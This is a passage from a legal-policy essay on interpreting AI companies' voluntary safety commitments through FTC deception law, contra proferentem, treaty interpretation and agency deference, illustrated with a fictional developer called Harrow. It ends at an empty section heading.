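Consumer law applies to the impression a company created, which may differ from what its words strictly promised. Under the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC generally treats safety claims as meeting the last condition.

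An express claim, such as "outside experts test every model", means what it states. To find an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole document, including which phrases appear together. Listerine's label placed the slogan "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC decided that together they implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. The FTC judges the net impression, and fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. A developer that announces "we test every model" on its home page may get little protection from the words "as appropriate" deep inside its framework.

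Claims of fact also imply that the company has grounds for them. If a developer has never tested its safeguards but states that they block attempts to make weapons, the statement is deceptive even if it turns out to be true. Adding "we believe" may not help much, because the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, and the developer is an expert on its own model.

Vague wording isn't a complete defence either. The FTC's examples of deception include a seller that repeatedly failed to meet its guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery. "Prompt" has no sharp boundary, but the FTC could still find that the seller hadn't delivered promptly.

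The law firm Kelley Drye applies this test to the July 2023 AI pledges in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. It concedes that the pledges contain "wiggle room", but argues that the FTC would look at the message to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". The firm draws on the FTC's many privacy cases, but admits that most ended in settlements. Judges have therefore seldom had to rule on the FTC's readings. State officials have similar powers. In October 2026, eight states followed Florida in suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*.

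But few ordinary consumers will read a safety framework. Its readers are mostly researchers, regulators, journalists and the security staff of business customers. The FTC's test allows for this, because the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. For example, it assesses a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. We should therefore read a framework as an informed outsider would, and a launch announcement as a customer would. Expert knowledge can also count against the company. Two days of safety testing might impress a customer, but a researcher will know how little testers can do in that time.

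Reasonable outsiders may also disagree about what a statement means. The FTC holds a seller liable if a statement has two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, even if the false one misleads only "a significant minority". But it disregards foolish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

That works for deception, because a company can fix the problem by rewording the claim. It works badly for deciding what a promise requires. Some readers take "responsible disclosure" of a security flaw to mean telling the public at once, and others take it to mean telling the affected company first and the public later. No company could do both. To decide whether a company kept a promise, a reader should choose the best-supported meaning and use a tie-breaker only if none is clearly better. How often careful readers disagree is an empirical question that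 legal doctrine can't answer.

### Doubt and the party who wrote the words

The traditional tie-breaker is contra proferentem, the rule that resolves remaining doubt against the party that wrote the text. Kryla-Cudna (2025) traces it to Roman law and finds some form of it in most modern legal systems. Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, courts choosing among reasonable meanings generally prefer the one that works against the party who supplied the words. California's *Civil Code Section 1654* (2024) instead resolves doubt against "the party who caused the uncertainty to exist", who is usually but not always the drafter. In the chicken case, for example, the seller wrote the confirmation, but the importer's cable had already used the word "chicken".

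A North Carolina appeal court gave the reasons for the rule in *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), reproduced on Open Casebook. The author is more likely to have protected its own interests and known where the wording was uncertain, and may even have left the meaning obscure on purpose. The author can also usually remove the doubt with the least effort, by adding a sentence before publication.

None of these reasons shows what the words mean, which is why courts generally apply the rule last. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamps Plus, Inc., et al. v. Varela* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it applies "only as a last resort", once the ordinary methods have failed. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation* (2023), jurors must first consider all their other instructions on meaning, and read the contract against its drafter only if they still can't agree. If they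 started with the rule, they could skip the evidence, and an accuser with any plausible reading would win.

Even as a last resort, courts use the rule only to choose among reasonable readings. *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1892, concerned an advertisement that promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the company's smoke ball three times a day for two weeks. The advertisement set no time limit, so on the harshest reading the company owed £100 to anyone who finished the two weeks and caught influenza at any later time. One judge said that this reading would be "pushing too far" the practice of reading words against their author. Louisa Carlill still won, because she fell ill while she was using the ball.

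Courts often relax the rule against the drafter when both sides are sophisticated. In *Joyner*, a landowner and a property developer disagreed about whether their lease required the developer to put up buildings by a deadline or only to get the land ready for them. The trial judge read the clause against the developer as its drafter and ruled for the landowner. The appeal court held that this was a mistake, because both sides knew the property business and had negotiated the clause closely, and nothing showed that the developer had chosen its wording. California is less willing to make this exception. According to the Judicial Council of California, the state's Supreme Court approved a jury instruction on the rule in 2008 even though the parties had negotiated their contract.

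### Whether the rule suits a framework with one author

The reasons for the rule apply more strongly to a safety framework than to most contracts. The company chooses every word, usually with lawyers' help, and can revise the text whenever it likes, while readers have no chance to negotiate. The reasons apply less strongly to the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, because governments and several companies helped write those texts and a signer may not have chosen the phrase in dispute.

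A company could object that the rule also exists to protect people who had to accept someone else's terms. Dissenting in an earlier arbitration case, *DIRECTV v. Imburgia* (2015), Justice Ginsburg described a drafter who locks another party into an ambiguous term and then profits from it. Members of the public aren't locked into a safety framework, and they paid nothing for it. This objection has some force when the framework is purely voluntary, but less under SB 53, where the framework sets the company's own legal duty. If the company also got the benefit of every doubt about the standard it wrote, it would have two advantages that regulated businesses rarely have.

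The company could also cite the majority opinion in *Lamps Plus* to argue that its voluntary commitment covers only what it actually agreed to. In that case, an employer's arbitration agreement was unclear about whether employees could arbitrate their claims as a group, and a lower court had read the doubt against the employer. The Supreme Court reversed because group arbitration requires real consent, which a tie-breaking rule can't establish. But the decision rested on the Federal Arbitration Act, and no similar statute protects companies that write safety frameworks.

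The most practical worry is that the rule may punish openness, because a developer that publishes forty pages gives its critics more sentences to argue over than one that publishes four. However, the rule applies only where there is doubt, and "Two outside teams will each test the model for ten working days" leaves far less doubt than "we will carry out appropriate testing". Among companies that address a subject, the rule therefore favours the precise ones. It gives them no advantage over companies that stay silent, although SB 53 limits silence by requiring large developers to cover ten topics. Readers could also penalise openness less by applying the rule only to promises, and not to the background and examples that explain them. Whether companies would respond to strict reading by promising less is a separate question.

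On balance, the rule suits frameworks that one company writes alone, as long as readers consider all the evidence before applying it. It should settle only what the promise meant. The accuser should still have to prove what the company did, and a company that followed a reasonable reading in good faith has a strong claim to a lower penalty.

### One clause from start to finish

Suppose a fictional developer, Harrow, publishes this promise in its framework: "Independent experts will test every new model's safeguards before release, and we will fix any serious weakness they find."

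Harrow's security team, which had no part in building its newest model, tests the model's safeguards and finds that a skilled biologist can get past them in about two days. Harrow releases the model a week later and fixes the flaw a month after that. When critics accuse it of breaking the promise, Harrow replies that its security team was independent of the model's builders, that it never promised to fix flaws before release, and that this flaw wasn't serious.

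"Independent" could mean independent of the model's builders or independent of the company. The rest of the framework refers to "internal testers" and "external testers", but this sentence uses neither phrase, so both sides can claim support from the text. However, Harrow's launch announcement told customers that they "don't have to take our word for it", which makes little sense if Harrow's own employees did the testing. AI researchers also generally use "independent evaluation" for work by outside organisations. Harrow could point out that the Paris Call refers to "independent third-party evaluation", which suggests that "independent" alone does not mean third-party. But Harrow hired outside testers for its previous three models, which suggests that it knew how people understood the promise. The critics have met their burden without relying on contra proferentem, and Harrow broke the first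 half of its promise.

The promise to fix weaknesses has no deadline. The critics read it as requiring repairs before release, since testing achieves little if the company can release the model with the flaws unfixed. Harrow reads it as allowing a reasonable time, as courts often do. Suppose that neither the announcement nor Harrow's past conduct settles the matter. The critics would lose this point on the burden of proof alone, as in the chicken case. Contra proferentem reverses that result, because Harrow wrote the sentence and could have added "within 60 days". The critics' reading also passes the test from *Carlill*, since a reasonable person could easily understand the promise that way.

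If Harrow had instead negotiated the same sentence with a large bank whose lawyers had revised it, *Joyner* would be a good reason not to apply the rule. The bank would have to prove that the repairs were due before release, and it would fail on this evidence.

"Serious" is harder, because it is vague rather than ambiguous. A flaw that a novice could exploit in an hour is plainly serious, and one that takes a team of specialists six months to find probably isn't. Informed readers could reasonably disagree about a two-day attack by a skilled biologist, so the rule, if extended to vague words, would count it as serious. But the rule works only once someone has decided that a case is open to reasonable disagreement, and it gives no method for deciding that. Two readers who accept the rule could still disagree about whether it makes a three-week attack count as serious.

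## Reading in good faith and for the promise's purpose, as treaties are read

One way to decide whether a three-week attack reveals a "serious" weakness is to ask what Harrow's promise to fix such weaknesses was for. If Harrow's safeguards exist only to stop people with basic training from making a pathogen, a weakness that takes specialists three weeks to exploit probably isn't serious, but it probably is if the safeguards are also meant to stop trained biologists. International lawyers interpret treaties this way, reading the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The method works well for vague words and for companies that follow a promise's wording but not its purpose. It works less well when a text has several purposes, or when its author chose a precise term that doesn't serve the purpose.

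### The Vienna rules

Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the standard rules. Article 31 requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement. Article 32 lets readers use the drafting history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

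The Convention covers agreements between states, so it doesn't govern company pledges. But in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2009) applied the Convention's rules to an 1858 treaty, even though Nicaragua had never joined the Convention, because the rules reflect customary international law. There is a reasonable case for borrowing them for the Seoul commitments, a single text that sixteen companies accepted and two governments announced. The case is weaker for a framework that one company writes alone, and international courts have somewhat different rules for one-sided declarations by states.

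### The Seoul pledge, step by step

The Seoul signers promised to show that they develop AI responsibly "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the February 2025 summit in France. Suppose Harrow signed, and published a two-page document a week before the summit. In it, Harrow writes that it takes severe risks seriously, reviews every model internally and will set thresholds once the science matures. Harrow says it has kept its promise.

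Good faith rules out treating the promise as a formality. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that a state with a duty to adopt climate policies doesn't fulfil it by adopting just any policies. But Harrow may sincerely believe it is too early to set thresholds, and good faith alone doesn't determine what a framework must contain.

The ordinary meaning of the words settles the deadline and the need to publish, but "framework" could describe a two-page document. The signers also promised to set thresholds at which risks would be "deemed intolerable", without specifying who would make that judgment. The law firm Freshfields took this to mean the company itself. On that reading Harrow can choose its own thresholds, but it must still set some. Signers "will" set out thresholds, but the thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors such as governments,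 so a signer that consulted nobody has a better defence than one that set no thresholds.

Article 31 also gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and its references to models cover only those. A company that trailed its rivals could argue that it had no models for a framework to cover, but the promise to publish by the summit doesn't depend on having a frontier model. A framework is also most useful if it exists before a dangerous model is built.

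The context counts heavily against Harrow. The eighth commitment mentions the adequacy of a company's safety framework "as described under I-VI", which links the framework to the earlier commitments on thresholds, safeguards and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The AGORA copy ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and nobody can assess that for a company that has no thresholds.

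The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), a companion document from the same summit, reports that 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons. Article 31 counts a related document as context only if all the parties made it, or if some made it and the others accepted it as related. The companies were not parties to the nations' statement, so it is better treated as one of the surrounding circumstances under Article 32.

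The purpose of the pledge supports the same reading as the context. Under its three headings, companies commit to managing risks effectively, being accountable and being appropriately transparent to outsiders. A promise to set thresholds at some later date does little to further any of these aims.

The parties to a treaty can change how it is interpreted by later agreement. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The ICJ held that the parties' decisions in 2021 and 2023 had made 1.5°C the primary goal. The Seoul signers have made no comparable joint decision, but most of the frameworks that METR compared contain thresholds, which supports the stricter reading. Harrow can't change the meaning of the pledge by publishing a thin document, because practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree.

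This part of Article 31 doesn't transfer well to company pledges, however. Each party to a treaty both makes and receives promises, so it has a reason to object when another party falls short. The Seoul signers made their promises mainly for the benefit of governments and the public. If all of them weakened their frameworks together, their shared practice would count under this rule as evidence that the pledge allowed weaker frameworks. Anyone who applies the rule to company pledges should therefore give little weight to practice that suits the companies, unless the governments involved have accepted it too.

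Harrow has already lost by this point, but Article 32 lets a reader check the result. In the UK government's press release on the pledge, one supporter looked forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit, which suggests that signers expected to bring something worth discussing. *Treaty Interpretation* (Gardiner, 2015) points out that Article 32 is easier to satisfy than it looks, and a reader may always use such material to confirm a meaning. But the order still matters, so Harrow can't start with private emails in which the signers told each other that two pages would do, and use them to override a text that is clear in context.

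### Commerce on the San Juan River

In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, the ICJ had to apply the words of an 1858 treaty to new facts. Under the treaty, Nicaragua owns the San Juan River, but Costa Rica has a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would limit the right to boats carrying goods. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and argued that the right covered tourist boats, among others.

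*Objetos* can mean either things or purposes, so the court looked at the context. The words that follow in the treaty, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", make sense after "commerce" but not after "articles of trade". Another article of the treaty used *objetos* to mean purposes. An unratified treaty from the year before used a different phrase, *artículos de comercio*, for goods. In 1887, both countries gave an arbitrator English translations that read "for the purposes of commerce".

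Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods and didn't include services. The court held that the original meaning didn't matter. When a treaty of very long or unlimited duration uses a generic term whose meaning the parties knew was likely to change, a court should generally presume that they intended the term to follow current usage. Carrying passengers for a real fare is commerce today, so Costa Rica's right covered tourist boats.

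The same test helps with some doubts about AI pledges. "Current best practices" in the Seoul text is a generic term in a pledge with no end date, so a signer can't satisfy it in 2026 with 2024 testing methods. The test also supports reading "current industry frontier" in the July 2023 White House pledges as a moving standard, although the list of named models still counts against that reading. It doesn't help with OpenAI's 20% promise, because the words "to date" fix the amount.

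The court also refused to read Costa Rica's right narrowly just because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. In its view, a clause that limits a state's powers should be interpreted like any other. Under this approach, a reader would not interpret an AI company's commitments narrowly just because they restrict its business, or start by counting every doubt against the company.

The same judgment also dealt with villagers on the Costa Rican bank, who used the river to take children to school and to reach doctors, which isn't commerce. The court inferred a minimal right to make such journeys from the treaty as a whole, rather than stretching the word "commerce" to cover them. It reasoned that the two countries could not have meant to cut the villagers off from the river when they drew the border along the bank. A reader can treat the Seoul promise to assess risks "before deploying" a model in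 the same way. The same sentence requires assessment "across the AI lifecycle", which naturally includes use by a company's own staff, so "deploying" doesn't need to be stretched to cover it.

### A state that writes its own target

Suppose Harrow replaces its two pages with a full framework, but sets its only biological threshold at a model that can design, make and release a pandemic pathogen without human help. Outsiders could tell whether a model had crossed that threshold, but a model that coaches a novice through making a pathogen would not trigger any of the promised safeguards.

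The closest parallel in international law is the national climate pledge. Each party to the Paris Agreement writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and updates it every five years. Just Security reported that the United States and Kuwait argued before the ICJ that nobody could review the contents of these pledges. The judges unanimously adopted an advisory opinion rejecting this view. The opinion isn't binding on states, as the textbook chapter *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* notes, but it is the court's interpretation of a binding treaty.

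The ICJ started from the clause under which each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" its pledges. That clause doesn't specify what a pledge must contain, but it doesn't give states complete freedom either. Under the treaty's next paragraph, each new pledge "will represent a progression" and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". The court held that pledges have to become more demanding over time, and that each must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. It rejected some states' argument that the paragraph was only encouragement because it used "will" and not "shall". One of its reasons was that the treaty also requires states to explain and account for their pledges, which would be pointless if any pledge would do.

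"Adequate contribution" is itself vague, so the court interpreted it using a standard of due diligence, meaning the care that a state in that position ought to take. The standard is strict because climate change is so dangerous, and each state must do its utmost when it sets its target. The court expects more of states with greater resources and larger past emissions.

Due diligence also governs how a state carries out its pledge. The state must make its best efforts to meet its target, using measures reasonably capable of achieving it, but it doesn't guarantee success. Under the wider duty to prevent environmental harm, the court said, due diligence requires states to enforce their rules as well as pass them, seek the scientific information they need, use readily available technology, take account of current standards (including non-binding ones) and assess risks. They can't use scientific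 uncertainty as a reason to delay. The standard can rise as knowledge improves.

Much of this reasoning applies to Harrow. The Seoul signers promised to be transparent about their frameworks and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their adequacy. Those promises would make little sense if a signer could meet its commitments with a threshold that no foreseeable model could reach. Due diligence is also a workable standard for judging safeguards. Harrow may have kept its promise if it used the best available methods and an expert still got past them. If it skipped a cheap safeguard that its competitors all use, it probably broke the promise, even if nobody exploited the gap.

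But the Seoul text is weaker than the Paris Agreement. The signers didn't promise their "highest possible ambition", or that each framework would be stricter than the last, and they left themselves room to change course. The ICJ could also rely on a numerical temperature goal and a separate duty in customary law to prevent environmental harm, and the Seoul pledge has no equivalent of either. Reading the pledge for its purpose therefore supports a minimum standard, that a framework's thresholds must be able to catch the severe risks they are meant to manage, but not a general ban on weakening a framework.

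### A code with its own instructions for readers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, settles some of these questions because it includes guidance on how to interpret it. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose "systemic" risks of large-scale harm.

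The chapter begins with recitals, introductory clauses that explain its aims. Under one of them, readers are to interpret the commitments in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This approach is described there as especially important because AI develops so fast. The glossary defines "appropriate" measures as those suitable and necessary for that objective. A signer that decides outside testing isn't appropriate must therefore explain why the objective doesn't require it, and can't simply cite cost or convenience. Under another recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

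METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows how much such definitions can affect what a company must do. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so a signer that only matches its competitors may fall short. The Code also requires each framework to give a high-level description of the company's processes for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". The glossary defines risk assessment to include three of the Code's commitments, and two more cover mitigation, so METR concludes that a framework must describe how the company will meet all five.

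The Code also has an official reader, the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its models, and require it to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking the Act, not the Code, so a signer that departed from the Code could still argue that it had met its legal duties in another way.

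### How far purpose can stretch

Critics of purposive interpretation object that a reader can describe a purpose narrowly or broadly, and that the choice may decide the case. This objection applies to the Seoul text, which opens by referring to "safe and trustworthy AI". A campaigner could quote that phrase to argue that signers must pause all development. The signers also affirm that they will build AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", which a company could quote to justify releasing a medical research model before finishing its risk assessment.

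Neither argument fits the rest of the text. The signers promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and "before" can't mean "after", however many patients the model might help. They promised to hold back a model only if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds, so the pledge doesn't include the campaigner's general pause either. The ICJ similarly rejected Costa Rica's argument that "commerce" included almost any dealings between people, because that reading would have left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with virtually no effect. Purpose should help a reader choose among meanings that the words can bear, and the best evidence of purpose is usually the clause or heading closest to the disputed words.

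These limits constrain courts only loosely. The same court gave the villagers a right that no clause of the treaty mentions. It kept the right small and tied it to the position of the border, but another court might have inferred a larger right or none at all. Purposive interpretation is most reliable for rejecting readings that would leave a promise with no effect, and much less reliable for creating new duties.

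Reading for purpose is also difficult when a rule's words are clear but badly chosen. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules that use a proxy, an easily checked term that stands in for the real aim. In an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule bans "vehicles" from a park. If the aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban covers too much, since it also keeps out electric cars. If the aim is to prevent loud music, it covers too little, because people can still bring in speakers.

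The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full orbit. The missile didn't break the treaty under the accepted meaning of "in orbit", but it allowed the kind of surprise attack from space that the United States had reason to fear. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

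American judges faced a similar gap in a 1992 law on home recording, which required royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court admitted its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but still followed the law's plain words.

AI rules rely heavily on such proxies, which can quickly become outdated, as SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations might. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a set speed, but had to raise the limit from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less computing power than SB 53's threshold, and no good-faith reading of "more than 10^26" would cover that model.

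The article recommends frequent review and a clause stating each rule's purpose, since even strictly textualist judges must respect such a clause. It concedes there is little empirical evidence on how well purpose clauses work. They help most when a text gives both the aim and the proxy for it. METR's template, for example, sets a cyber threshold at a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The proxy is a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

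Suppose Harrow adopts this wording, and its new model solves only 40% of the challenges but breaks into several real companies during a test, at low cost and without human help. Harrow could argue that the 50% figure defines the threshold, so the model hasn't crossed it. Someone reading for the commitment's purpose would answer that the figure is only a way of detecting the capability described in the sentence before it, and that the break-ins are better evidence of that capability. The second reading is stronger, because the first would make the description of the danger redundant. If Harrow had published the 50% figure alone, its critics could not have relied on that description, and Harrow would probably have won the argument.

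## Letting the company's own reading stand if it is reasonable

A fourth way to read a vague commitment is to accept the company's own reading if it is reasonable, even if an outsider would have read the words differently. Lawyers call this deference. It makes use of the company's expertise: Harrow's engineers probably know better than any judge how dangerous a model is when it solves 40% of a set of hacking challenges. The case for deference is strong when a company makes a technical judgement and records it before any dispute, but weak for ordinary words such as "independent" or "before". A popular argument for deference is that companies would promise less if outsiders read their commitments more strictly, but there is little evidence for this.

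Supporters of deference argue first that the company knows more than outsiders do. It wrote the framework, ran the tests and saw whether its safeguards worked, so outsiders who dispute whether a weakness is "serious" may be guessing at things its security team has measured. Supporters also argue that the science changes faster than the framework's text. Suppose a framework promises a particular biology test, and within a year every new model gets full marks on it. A company that switched to a harder test would depart from the framework's wording but do more for safety.

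Supporters also worry that if critics or courts punish a company for every vague promise, its lawyers will remove such promises, and the public will lose some that the company would have kept.

### What American courts give an agency

American courts have long deferred to government agencies in this way, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) sets out when they should. James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs refused him. He reopened the claim in 2006 and won, but the department paid him only from that year. Its regulation allowed earlier payments if it had overlooked "relevant" service records, and Kisor had found two that confirmed he had fought in a particular operation. The department argued that the records weren't relevant because it had never doubted he fought there and had refused him only because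 its psychiatrist found no post-traumatic stress disorder. An appeal court thought both readings of "relevant" were reasonable and accepted the department's.

The Supreme Court kept the doctrine, which lawyers call *Auer* deference after a 1997 case, but told the appeal court to reconsider because it had deferred too quickly. Justice Kagan, writing for four of the nine justices, gave the reasons for deferring. One is that the agency wrote the rule: "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." She gave more weight to the agency's expertise. For example, airport security rules restrict "liquids" and "gels". Whether a jar of truffle pâté counts depends on what makes gels dangerous and whether a hijacker could use the jar, and the security agency understands both better than a judge does. Deference also gives everyone the same answer, whereas different courts might disagree.

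Kagan conceded that the argument from authorship is weaker when the drafters never thought about the problem, and weaker still when a long time has passed since they wrote the rule. Both limits matter for AI, where many disputes are about abilities or incidents nobody foresaw when the company wrote its framework.

A majority of the Court agreed on the conditions. The regulation must still be genuinely ambiguous after the judge has studied its text, structure, history and purpose. The agency's reading must then be one of the meanings that remain possible. The Court stressed that an agency can fail this requirement.

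Courts don't defer to every reasonable reading. The reading must be the agency's official position, which excludes a speech by a mid-level official or an informal memo about a phone call. It must draw on the agency's expertise, so judges owe no deference on a common property-law term or the award of a lawyer's fee. An agency also gets no special authority over words it copied from a statute. The reading must also reflect "fair and considered judgment". Courts should not defer to a position that an agency adopts to win a lawsuit or to defend something it has already done, or to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects. They rarely defer to a reading that conflicts with an earlier one. When courts don't defer, they still give weight to the agency's view according to how persuasive its reasoning is.

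Like contra proferentem, deference applies only when every other method has left real doubt, but it resolves that doubt in the author's favour rather than against the author.

### Whether *Kisor* still stands

*Kisor* is still good law, though its future is uncertain. The Court split five to four on whether to keep the doctrine, and lower courts have since struggled to apply it consistently, according to Hammond and Walker's *Stare Decisis and Administrability* (2025). In 2024 the Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges may no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *Kisor* covers agencies' readings of their own regulations, so *Loper Bright* did not overrule it. But Squitieri's *Auer after Loper Bright* describes a view that the same logic defeats both doctrines, because each makes a judge accept an agency's conclusion about the law.

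A pending case concerns a closely related rule, that judges defer to the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. Kendrick Beaird received a longer sentence for illegally possessing a gun because it could take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one holding more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17, which he argues is an ordinary size today. The United States (2026) argued that judges must often still defer to such commentary, within the limits set by *Kisor*. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States* urged the justices to overrule *Kisor* itself.

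At the October 2026 hearing, Justice Gorsuch pressed his colleagues to extend *Loper Bright*, but most seemed unconvinced, according to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) listed no decision as of 2 December.

The hearing is relevant to AI commitments because "large" is vague in the same way as "adequate". Justice Alito asked how judges would decide what counts as large without the commentary. Beaird's lawyer suggested comparing the gun with the average one, but Alito doubted that this could work without some deference to what he called a policy call. The Commission's figure of 15 may be arbitrary, but it gives everyone the same threshold. A company that publishes its own figure for a "serious" weakness before testing a model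 can make a similar argument.

### One-sided declarations by states

International law protects a state that makes a one-sided promise in a different way, by reading the promise narrowly. In 1973 Australia sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The next year, while the case was pending, French officials made a series of public statements about ending the tests. A diplomatic note to New Zealand described the coming round as the last of its type "in the normal course of events". The French president then told a press conference that the round would be the last. In October the defence minister promised no atmospheric tests in 1975 and, when someone pointed out that he had left out that qualification, agreed that he had.

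The ICJ (1974) held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if other states give nothing in return and don't reply. But it also held that when a state limits its own freedom of action in this way, "a restrictive interpretation is called for".

The International Law Commission, a UN body, later turned the judgment into general principles. Under principle 7 of its *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a declaration creates obligations only if the state makes it "in clear and specific terms". If the scope of an obligation is in doubt, the reader must interpret it narrowly and give most weight to the text, together with its context and circumstances.

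Many company pledges would create no obligation if we read them this way. "Commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, is neither clear nor specific. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge would probably still bind the company, but only to 20% of the 2023 total, spread over four years however it liked. Even this generous rule wouldn't support Altman's later, company-wide account of the pledge, because a narrow reading still has to fit the words.

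The French case also shows that a narrow reading isn't always the most convenient one for the author. France's note had qualified its commitment, but the court read all of France's statements together and held that the later ones had removed that qualification. It also refused to assume that France had kept a power to change its mind arbitrarily. Under the Commission's principle 10, anyone assessing a withdrawal should consider what the declaration says about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

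A company that asks for the narrow reading should therefore have to accept the rest of the doctrine, including that its pledge binds it. Under American contract law, a bare pledge is usually unenforceable because nobody gave anything in return. The ICJ dropped that requirement for states, treating their pledges as binding but reading them narrowly. A company that wants a narrow reading and the freedom to abandon its pledge at will is asking for more than France got. It also has a weaker claim to the narrow reading, since the ICJ was protecting the freedom of action of sovereign states.

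### A test for companies

*Kisor* is a better model than the rule for states because its conditions depend on evidence that a company can produce. The table adapts these conditions. Because a company has an interest in the answer, it should have to prove that it meets every condition.

| Condition | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Real doubt | Informed readers who have studied the whole framework, its purpose and the company's past practice still disagree | A definition elsewhere in the framework, or a claim in the launch announcement, settles the point |
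| Reasonable reading | The reading fits the words and still requires the company to do something | The reading deletes a word, or would excuse any conduct at all |
| Official position | A published note from the board or the committee responsible for the framework | An engineer's post, or an anonymous remark to a reporter |
| Expertise used | Test results and a written explanation of how they support the reading | The dispute concerns a word like "every", "before" or "publish" |
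| No explanation invented after the event | A dated document from before the release, which the company also followed for earlier models | The reading first appears after the accusation, or contradicts an earlier one |

Harrow promised to fix "any serious weakness" that independent experts find. Suppose that, four months before release, its safety committee published a note defining a serious weakness as one that a trained biologist could exploit within ten working days. The committee explained that, in its trials, people who needed longer did no better than people using textbooks. Harrow had used the same definition for its two previous models. If outside testers then break the safeguards after three weeks, Harrow can fairly say that the weakness isn't serious. Its reading meets all five conditions, and a critic who would have chosen twenty days should accept it.

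The same note counts against Harrow if the attack takes two days. It also doesn't help Harrow with the word "independent", because whether a company's own security team counts as independent isn't a technical question, and Harrow's announcement and past practice had already settled it. If Harrow had written the ten-day note a week after the critics complained, the note would fail the last condition, however good its science. OpenAI's claim that a disputed passage in its GPT-5.3-Codex safety report merely clarified ambiguous wording in its framework would have to meet the same condition.

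The rule about copied words is useful too. A company earns deference by spelling out what a vague term means. If its framework only repeats the Seoul promise to keep risks "adequately mitigated", the company has added no expertise to the phrase and should get no special say over what it means.

This analogy has a serious weakness. Courts defer to agencies because they presume that Congress wanted them to, and agencies answer to an elected president. Nobody elected an AI company or gave it authority to interpret its promises to the public. Agencies also mostly interpret rules that bind other people, whereas a company interpreting its own framework is deciding how much it must do itself. SB 53 leaves the content of frameworks largely to developers, but that doesn't mean they also get to judge whether they have complied.

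This is a good reason to keep the conditions strict, and perhaps to treat the company's view only as strong evidence, which critics could still rebut. Courts could still give an agency's view that weaker form of respect if the Supreme Court overruled *Kisor*. The Chamber of Commerce, which wants *Kisor* overruled, still accepts that judges can learn from an agency's expertise.

### Do strict readers get fewer promises?

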